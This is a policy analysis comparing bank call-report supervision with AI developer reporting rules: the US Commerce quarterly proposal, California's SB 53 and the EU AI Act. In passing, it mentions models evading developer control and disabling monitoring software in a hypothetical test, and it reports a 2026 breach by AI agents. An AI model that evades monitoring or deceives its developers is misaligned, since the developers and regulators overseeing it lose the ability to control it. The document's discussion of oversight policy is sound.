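- They were reluctant to contradict recent ratings. In November 2021 a new team found six basic weaknesses in how SVB managed its liquidity, but staff questioned whether they could change a satisfactory rating from July so soon.
- They kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement between the regional Reserve Bank in San Francisco and the Board in Washington. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it.
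- Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this.
- In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the size at which a bank gets closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

The reviewers admit it is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. The claim about pressure rests partly on interviews with staff who had a motive to explain their own delay.

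In SVB's case, officials mostly failed to act on facts they already had. In mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's Board on the effects of rising rates and named SVB as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". The reviewers could not tell how this kind of work affected SVB's supervision. More questions on the call report would have done little to make officials act. However, officials had not considered in their monitoring how fast a close network of depositors could leave, and a quarterly report could not have tracked a two-day run.

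Rosengren and Comati (2026) trace the problem to American supervision in general, which they say encourages aggressive action after risks have turned into losses rather than when a bank first takes them on. The FDIC had already concluded in its history of the 1980s crisis that measuring risky characteristics was the best way to predict failure rates over the long term. But SVB's failure was unusual. In the data Correia and colleagues used, failed banks had one of the two best ratings in their last year before failure only 7% of the time.

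### Filings need examiners who can act

Call reports have worked best as a guide to where examiners should look. According to Cole and Gunther, supervisors used off-site monitoring to bring examinations forward, choose which parts of a bank to inspect and send their most experienced people to the weakest banks. Correia and colleagues found that examinations were on average 415 days apart for all banks but 177 days apart for banks in their last year.

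Published reports can do some good without an examiner. Before 1914, several states began requiring their banks to publish periodic statements. According to Correia and colleagues' summary, *Disclosure Regulation in the Commercial Banking Industry* (Granja, 2018) links requirements to publish in local newspapers with greater stability. But that was before federal deposit insurance, which now gives most depositors little reason to check their bank's statements.

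Correia and colleagues also provide unusually direct evidence of what examiners add. Many state banks alternate between state and federal examinations, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Some of these banks happened to be due for a federal examination in the 18 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, while others were not. All of them had to file call reports. The banks with stricter examiners reported more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% failed overall, and supervisors closed them about a year sooner, at a lower cost to the insurance fund. Some banks therefore stayed open mainly because their examiner was more lenient. A drawback of stricter examination was that the banks subject to it lent less during the crisis.

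In June 2026, *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* (Alix, 2026) reported a proposal to give measurable financial results more weight, and subjective risks less, in US regulators' CAMELS ratings. The change could make ratings more consistent between examiners, but it would also tie them more closely to figures that, at failing banks, have often been wrong until examiners checked them.

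## The 2023 executive order and the Commerce Department's quarterly reporting proposal

The United States came closest to a federal quarterly filing for AI developers in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring one. The rule was meant to carry out section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to. The order defined these as broadly applicable models, trained on broad data and with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted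 even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who held the model weights (the parameters), and how the company protected them, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws by acting as adversaries, and what the company had done in response.

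The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including companies that built no models, had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power. Officials could then have questioned a developer that reported a huge new cluster but no plans to train anything. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. Those rules relied on a different law and were not part of the quarterly proposal.

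The order set temporary thresholds, which Commerce could change. The table compares them with those in the 2024 proposal.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training compute, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
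| Network linking the machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of the machines | A single data center | No condition |

At full speed, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs achieve only part of that speed. At an assumed 40%, the run would take about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered clusters that could complete a reportable training run within roughly a month.

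The change to the network condition would have narrowed the reporting requirement, since a cluster whose machines exchanged data at 200 Gbit/s (billions of bits a second) would have met the order's test but not the proposal's. Removing the single-building condition could have broadened it, because two data centers linked by a fast enough network could arguably have counted as one cluster, even if each was below the computing threshold on its own.

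### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 survey

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act lets the president require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's books and premises. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, already used this power to survey industries that matter to the military.

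BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. By September it had answers from major developers and providers of computing power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Those answers are confidential. The best public evidence of what the survey asked is a later comment from SIIA, a software trade association, titled *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

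SIIA wrote that benchmarks (standard tests of general performance) were likely to change and that some developers might game them, so BIS would need to update the set it collected. It also wanted better questions about dangerous capabilities, less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development, and a more realistic account of the role of outside evaluators, who rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. The survey therefore seems to have covered test results and company decision-making as well as hardware. But it was a single request, and the order called for ongoing reporting.

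### The proposed quarterly rule

BIS published its quarterly reporting proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The rule would have applied to US companies, individuals and other organizations that conducted, or planned within six months to conduct, a training run above 10^26 operations. It would also have applied to those that acquired or developed a computing cluster above the rule's threshold for clusters, or planned to.

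Companies would have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security a notice by the 15th of April, July, October and January, listing the training runs and clusters they planned for the following six months. According to the proposal's explanatory text, reports would also have covered the quarter just ended. The draft regulation is less clear on this point. It applies to companies already engaged in these activities, but its paragraph on timing covers only planned activities.

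The notice could have been very short, since developers would have provided most of the information later, in response to questions from BIS. Those questions had to cover the same matters as the order, plus anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security, and BIS could have added other topics. A bank can read the call report form before the quarter ends, but an AI developer would have received its instructions and questions only after filing a notice.

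BIS estimated that up to 15 companies would exceed the thresholds and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It could not rule out that none would, because in 2024 the training threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use. Fifteen companies would have averaged 333 hours a year each, or about 83 hours a quarter, which is close to the estimate for the longest call report form. If only five companies had filed, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours a year each.

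### One company's notice and follow-up

Suppose the rule had taken effect and a developer planned to start training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on August 1. The developer would use a new cluster, due to open in June, with a theoretical speed of 1.5 × 10^20 operations a second.

The developer's April 15 notice would have to list both the cluster and the training run, because it would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would send its questions on April 25, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The developer would describe the planned run, the security of the data center and who will hold the weights. It would have no red-team results for the new model, which wouldn't exist yet, but it could report results for its earlier models.

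On June 2, BIS finds that the company has left out the cluster's location and gives it 14 days to submit a complete answer. On June 20, BIS asks whether outside contractors will be able to copy the weights. The company has seven days to answer such clarifying questions, though it can ask for more time. By June 27, officials have a full account of the run, five weeks before it starts.

The July 15 notice lists the training run again. Each quarterly notice covers the next six months, so officials normally see a plan twice. If the company has tripled the size of the run or moved it to another data center since April, BIS can ask why.

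At 40% of the cluster's theoretical speed, training takes about 58 days and ends in late September. The company reports the completed run in its October 15 notice, and BIS sends questions five days later. The company then has until November 19 to hand over its red-team results. If its own researchers start using the model on September 29, officials first see those results seven weeks later. The proposed rule would not have required the company to wait before using the model internally. Its listed topics also didn't include how much of the company's own work the model was doing, although BIS could have added that question.

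If the company then plans no more large runs or clusters, it must file nil returns for the next seven quarters. The last is due in July, 21 months after the October notice. It can then stop until it has something new to report. However, the company might not know whether it qualifies for nil returns, because it still operates the cluster. Three business groups asked BIS whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported.

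### Objections to the proposal

BIS had not published a final rule, which is where agencies usually respond to comments, so the replies below come from the proposal and from outside supporters.

The broadest objection was that BIS lacked legal authority for the rule. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called it an inappropriate use of emergency powers, because AI was not an emergency and the reporting would continue indefinitely. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had made a similar argument at a hearing in June 2024, telling Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had intended the Defense Production Act for securing munitions in wartime. Raimondo cited other uses of the act in reply, such as for semiconductors, according to the foundation's critical account, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*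 (2024).

Bullock (2024) gave the fullest reply in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, noting that Congress has expanded the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense to include critical infrastructure, homeland security, energy and space. Presidents of both parties have also used the act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during its energy crisis in 2000 and 2001. Bullock accepts that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994, so the proposal was new in that respect, but the act doesn't require a survey to end.

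Bullock also thought a lawsuit unlikely, because a developer covered by the rule would probably have to bring it. Anthropic and OpenAI both commented on the rule without objecting to mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock's reading of the statute is persuasive, but courts had little occasion to test that reading because the rule had not taken effect when the order was revoked.

Because it relied on a defense law, BIS also had to justify each question on defense grounds. Training plans would show whether the government needed to encourage more development, and red-team results would show how far the military could rely on a model. A question about AI research automation would be harder to justify this way. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize such reports explicitly.

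Commenters also worried that hackers would target the reports, which would have put the plans and security arrangements of several leading AI companies in one place. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment and its password in separate emails offers little protection if an attacker gets into the inbox. It suggested a secure online portal and an isolated system for storing the answers. CCIA, another trade group, asked BIS in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) to collect as little data as possible and to state that reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

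BIS had already said it would treat the reports as confidential. Section 705 forbids disclosure unless the president decides that keeping the information secret is contrary to the national defense, but it doesn't protect the reports from theft. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The draft required companies to email their notices and nil returns, but left the method for submitting detailed answers to later instructions. Even a notice could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, because it would reveal a company's largest training runs months in advance.

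The business groups also considered quarterly reporting too frequent. CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them only once. Anthropic asked for twice a year, according to Bullock. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. All three business groups said that the estimate of 333 hours was too low, but none gave an alternative figure. The Chamber said a company would need time from the people who run its computers, build and test its models, forecast customer demand and give legal advice.

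BIS argued that a regular schedule would give officials timely information while letting companies plan ahead. Companies with no changes since their last report could have said so, which would have met part of the complaint. Less frequent filing would also have required companies to report their plans further ahead. If companies filed once a year, on January 15, and listed six months of plans, a training run that began in August would not appear in any report before it started.

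The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, supported the rule but asked for extra reports when something significant and unexpected happened. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) also suggested basing the frequency of reports on the typical length of large training runs. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the imagined company's cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 19 days, so a run could start and finish between two quarterly notices.

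Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also objected to using compute thresholds at all. CCIA and SIIA accepted them but said that companies needed a common method of counting operations. The draft had settled part of this by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without that convention, one company might report 6 × 10^25 operations for a run that another would report as 1.2 × 10^26, and only the second would have to file.

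CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear. The draft defined it as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes pretraining and fine-tuning, but did not specify whether to add together the operations used in each stage. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be over the threshold even though neither stage would be on its own. California's later law avoids this problem by counting the stages together.

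The proposal also relied on companies to report accurately. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, asked for a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel through which employees could report to the government. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel for employees and third parties. With such a channel, an engineer could have told BIS about a training run that the company had left out of its report.

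### Revocation and present status

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the instruction to Commerce to collect the reports, but it didn't automatically withdraw the proposed rule.

The Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, reproduced that September in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the proposal at the "final rule stage". Agencies expect to act on rules at that stage within 12 months, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda*.

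That listing is weak evidence that the administration meant to adopt the rule. A plan to rescind Biden's rule on AI chip exports was listed at the same stage, so the stage covered repeals as well as new requirements. The list also marked new entries, and the reporting rule was not one of them, so officials may have just carried it over. Commerce has since issued a 2026 agenda, and it is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal. When its status was last confirmed, in September 2025, the rule was unfinished.

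A later president could try to revive the idea under section 705, if that power is still in force. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them by five years, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the act was still going to energy projects. The government may have committed that money earlier, so the spending doesn't establish that Congress renewed the power to demand reports.

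In June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that relies on voluntary cooperation. Bills now before Congress would give reporting a statutory basis.

### Reporting plans instead of positions

A call report states a bank's position on a past date, whereas the Commerce notice mainly covered plans for the next six months. Reporting a training run in advance lets officials ask about security before there are any weights to steal. A report on past activity could tell them about the run only after it had begun.

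A company's plans are harder to check than a bank's financial position. Suppose a company reports on April 15 that it has no large training runs planned, then starts one on May 3. It may have changed its mind, or its April report may have been false. Officials would have reason to be suspicious, because a run of that size takes a lot of preparation, but they would need the company's budgets and internal messages to find out. Managers could also delay formal approval until April 16 and argue that they had no plan on the filing date. This would be similar to window dressing, with the company timing its decisions the way a bank times its deposits.

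A filing that covered both plans and past activity would make this harder. If the July report also had to list every large run since April, with its dates and compute, officials could compare that list with the April plans, much like an edit check, and ask about any difference.

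## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California began requiring some frontier developers to report to the state on a schedule while the Commerce Department's quarterly rule was still unfinished. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It was the first US law written specifically for frontier AI, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar ones. SB 53 requires four kinds of filing, including a confidential summary of risks from internal use that is normally due every three months.

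### Who has to file

Under SB 53, a company's duties depend on its compute and revenue. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

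Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, a status that depends on revenue, which is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. A startup could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, solely for its own research. With no sales, it wouldn't be a large frontier developer and wouldn't have to give the state a summary of the model's risks. It would have to report certain incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

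The filings deal with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
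- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and risks from lawful federal government activities. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

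### The four filings

| Filing | Who files it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, any appropriate authority |
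| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies | Office of Emergency Services |

The framework describes how a company handles catastrophic risk and must cover ten matters, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company chooses its own approach to each matter, but it violates the act if it doesn't follow its framework. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification.

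Smaller developers' transparency reports need only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company can include all this in the model card or system card it publishes with a new model. The duty begins only when the company makes a model available for others to use, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need a report.

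Fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

### Which incidents count

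The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

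Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's strongest model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. An AI agent's break-in to another company's systems might not qualify either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded that a breach by OpenAI's agents in 2026 did not.

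An incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. In an emergency, the developer may send the 24-hour notice to the police or another suitable agency. It must still report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

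In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that the state laws require incident reports but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep. A developer could therefore report a model's deception in three sentences, and the relevant logs might no longer exist by the time officials asked for more detail.

### The quarterly summary

The act requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this requirement particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, whereas transparency reports cover only released models.

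This provision applies to assessments a company has made and doesn't itself require any. Suppose two companies each use an unreleased model to write most of their research code. Company A runs 40 trials to test whether its model will disable the software that monitors it, and the model does so in three of them. If the company treats this as an assessment of catastrophic risk, its next summary has to cover it. Company B runs no trials and may have nothing to summarize. An official comparing the two would see a warning about A and nothing about B, although B's model may be just as dangerous. Kolt and colleagues' objection that a duty to hand over results may deter testing applies directly to this rule.

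Company B's framework must still describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and B must follow it. If B has promised to test every model before using it extensively, skipping the tests is a violation. But the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation if B has written only that it tests internal models when its managers think it necessary.

The act doesn't mention nil returns. If B sends nothing, officials can't tell whether it made no assessments or made some and withheld them. Under a rule like the one in the Commerce proposal, B would have to declare that it had assessed nothing, and could face a fine if that declaration was false.

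The act also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A company could arguably comply with two paragraphs that leave out the model's name, its training compute, the tests and the scores. The company doesn't have to report how much of its research the model does, because the summary covers only risk assessments. The imaginary developer that raised internal research from 20% to 55% of its inference compute over three quarters might never tell California about the change.

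The three-month interval is a default. A company can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, and the act doesn't require the office to approve it. If a company reported every January and assessed a model in February, officials might not hear about the assessment for 11 months. Reports on different schedules would also cover different periods, making companies harder to compare.

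The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them, because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety. This makes sense for some details, such as exactly how a model got around its monitoring. However, the act does little to make officials use the summaries. It requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries. It expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries. The office's annual report to the legislature covers only incidents. If several companies described the same worrying trend, only a few employees of an emergency agency might learn of it, and the act gives them no express power to question the companies or inspect their records.

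### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models and required developers to undergo independent audits and be able to shut a model down completely. If a model caused certain harms or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat offense.

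In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed bill, turned SB 53 into a transparency measure that drew on those recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

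Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further before passing it, in response to opponents' concerns. The committee's analysis lists the changes, including these:

| | Earlier versions | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
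| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Most categories require actual harm |
| Changing which developers the act covers | Attorney general could issue regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

Confidentiality is a particular problem for the quarterly summary because the final act doesn't require audits. If companies had to publish their internal assessments, outside researchers could criticize a thin one. A required auditor could check even secret assessments against the company's records. Without either, officials depend mainly on employees to tell them when a summary is misleading.

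The act forbids companies from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections.

Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also opposed it.

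### The portal and the first year of filings

Companies submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure online portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. The office's cybersecurity center handles the filings. Cal OES's public instructions for the summaries repeat the relevant sentence of the act and add no template or list of questions.

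Little is public about what companies filed in 2026. The office's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so it may have little to publish if it received only one or two reports. The act doesn't require the office to reveal how many companies sent internal-use summaries. Journalists and researchers can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but they can't check whether a company met its quarterly reporting duty.

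The California Department of Technology must also make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. Under the act, it must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. The act doesn't currently require a company to tell the state when it passes the compute or revenue threshold, so the Office of Emergency Services could be unaware that a company owes it a summary.

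### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53, but some differences remain, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Like California, New York requires developers to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

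When Hochul signed New York's act, her office announced that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also announced a new oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks and already works with regular filings and examinations. California's reports go to an agency that mainly deals with emergencies. New York's new registration portal also gives officials a list of companies, so they can see whose report is missing.

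*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This could help a state that receives little information itself, but states would still need legal permission to share each kind of report.

Dunne (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently coordinated set. They share their scope, definitions and core duties. All three include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute. New York adds an oversight office, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. No other US jurisdiction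 requires such an audit, according to Dunne.

An auditor with access to Company B's records could discover that it had tested nothing. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. But accountants check a company's books against standards that the company didn't write. If AI auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. The Illinois law is not yet in force, so there is no evidence of how strict its audits will be.

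All three laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, this option covers incident reporting. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent, and a company that chooses it and then violates it also violates state law. A different section of the act requires the internal-use summary, so developers would apparently still have to submit it even if a federal rule replaced the incident reports.

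### Arguments over whether SB 53 is too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step in 2025 but argued that it would be a poor model for a federal law. It quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act also sets no minimum for those commitments. In ARI's example, a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. The act doesn't require a company to reduce a serious catastrophic risk that it finds in a model the public is already using. ARI also wanted federal agencies to be able to update the rules and respond to emergencies.

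Supporters reply that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers need before they write stricter rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

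That is a good reason not to dictate safety practices yet, but it doesn't justify such a loose quarterly summary. The state could require every company to report which internal models it had tested, how, and with what results, even if it had tested none. This would leave companies free to manage risk as they chose while giving lawmakers much better evidence. The act's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the summary has no standard content. The case for transparency also depends on somebody verifying what companies disclose, and lawmakers removed the audits that would have helped.

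Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should build on SB 53. They recommend that the state improve its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' practices, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The decisions they consider important include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. Several of them have ties to the policy or the industry, which give them unusual knowledge of the law but also mean they are not neutral judges of it. Singer was also a lead writer of the report that inspired SB 53, one coauthor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another works at Anthropic.

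Others think the state laws cover too few models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that includes openly available models and agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold but doesn't require it. The legislature noted in the act that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

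The incidents of 2026 have increased pressure to strengthen the law. Constantin reported that in August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original bill. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

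## The EU AI Act's documentation and reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their models extensively, but they file little of this documentation on fixed dates. They keep most of it ready to provide on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. They have to send information unprompted only at certain moments, such as when a model is about to cross a compute threshold or after a serious incident.

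These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but didn't delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no changes to Articles 52 or 53, which cover notification and documentation.

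### The technical file

*Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and provide it to the AI Office or national authorities "upon request". The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 training operations for a general-purpose model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. That is a thousandth of the usual American threshold, so the duty applies to many companies that would not usually be considered frontier developers.

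*Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum contents. Most of them would also belong in a recurring filing:

| Subject | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing resources used, such as the number of operations |
| Training time | How long training took |
| Energy | Known or estimated consumption |
| Data | Type, origin and amount; how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it; checks for bias |
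| Design choices | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, what the model is meant to optimize for, and the reasons for the main choices |
| Evaluations | Results for every model; for models with systemic risk, also the criteria, metrics and methods |
| Adversarial testing | For models with systemic risk, a detailed description of internal and external testing, where applicable |

Officials could use some of these figures to check others. Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10^25 operations on chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second and draw 1,400 watts, including cooling. The run should consume about 19 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity meters show 60 gigawatt-hours, the developer may have made a mistake or left out some training. However, Annex XI allows a developer to estimate energy consumption from compute if the actual consumption is unknown. The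 two figures will then always agree, so comparing them can't reveal errors or omissions.

The act's technical documentation covers a single model, whereas a call report covers a whole bank. Annex XI does not require a company to report its total compute, its planned training runs or how much of its own research its models do. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company might never have to document a model it abandons before release.

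Article 53 allows the Commission to prescribe how developers measure compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". This power could standardize reporting by AI developers, as the call report's instruction book does for banks.

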